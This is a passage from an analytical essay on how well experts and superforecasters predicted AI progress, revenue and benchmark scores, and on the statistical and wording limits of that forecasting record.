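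Forecasts of the drivers of AI progress were good on chips but poor on how much research would achieve with them. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters what might cause progress to speed up. Both groups thought a faster build-up of computing power was unlikely and improvements after pretraining were the most likely source. That fits METR's later finding that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up at Anthropic. But they put the median chance of a threefold acceleration at only about 20%, even if tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects.

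Forecasters' other consistent error was underestimating revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Models that treat spending as a driver depend on accurate revenue forecasts, because customers now pay for much of the computing power.

Some forecasts missed because of problems with the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the 2025 survey forecast a score of 88% and *AI 2027* forecast 85%. Both were too high, and both exceeded the practical ceiling of about 84% implied by OpenAI's later audit. On Cybench, some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, so their forecasts depended on what companies would publish as much as on what models could do.

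### Limits of the record

The number of questions exaggerates the amount of evidence. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. At a correlation of 0.5, four benchmarks count as 1.6 questions and twenty count as only 1.9. One surprise, such as reasoning models working well, can make every forecast too low at once. Adding forecasters doesn't remove this kind of error either, because a median keeps any mistake that most people share.

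Questions about dates are also biased towards making forecasts look too late. By the end of 2026, events could show that a forecast of 2054 was too late, but not yet that it was too early. Benchmark questions with a fixed date avoid this problem, and forecasters underestimated progress on most of those too. But organisers choose questions whose answers are in doubt, and they tend to pick benchmarks on which models still score badly and so have much room to improve. A random sample of workplace tasks might have produced fewer surprises.

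Wording can also mislead. One LEAP question asked people to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, but the published summary treated the answers as ordinary probabilities. The two can differ widely, since someone who is 90% sure that progress will be slow might still expect 30% of the panel to call it fast. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the summary after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

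Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to larger ones. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.
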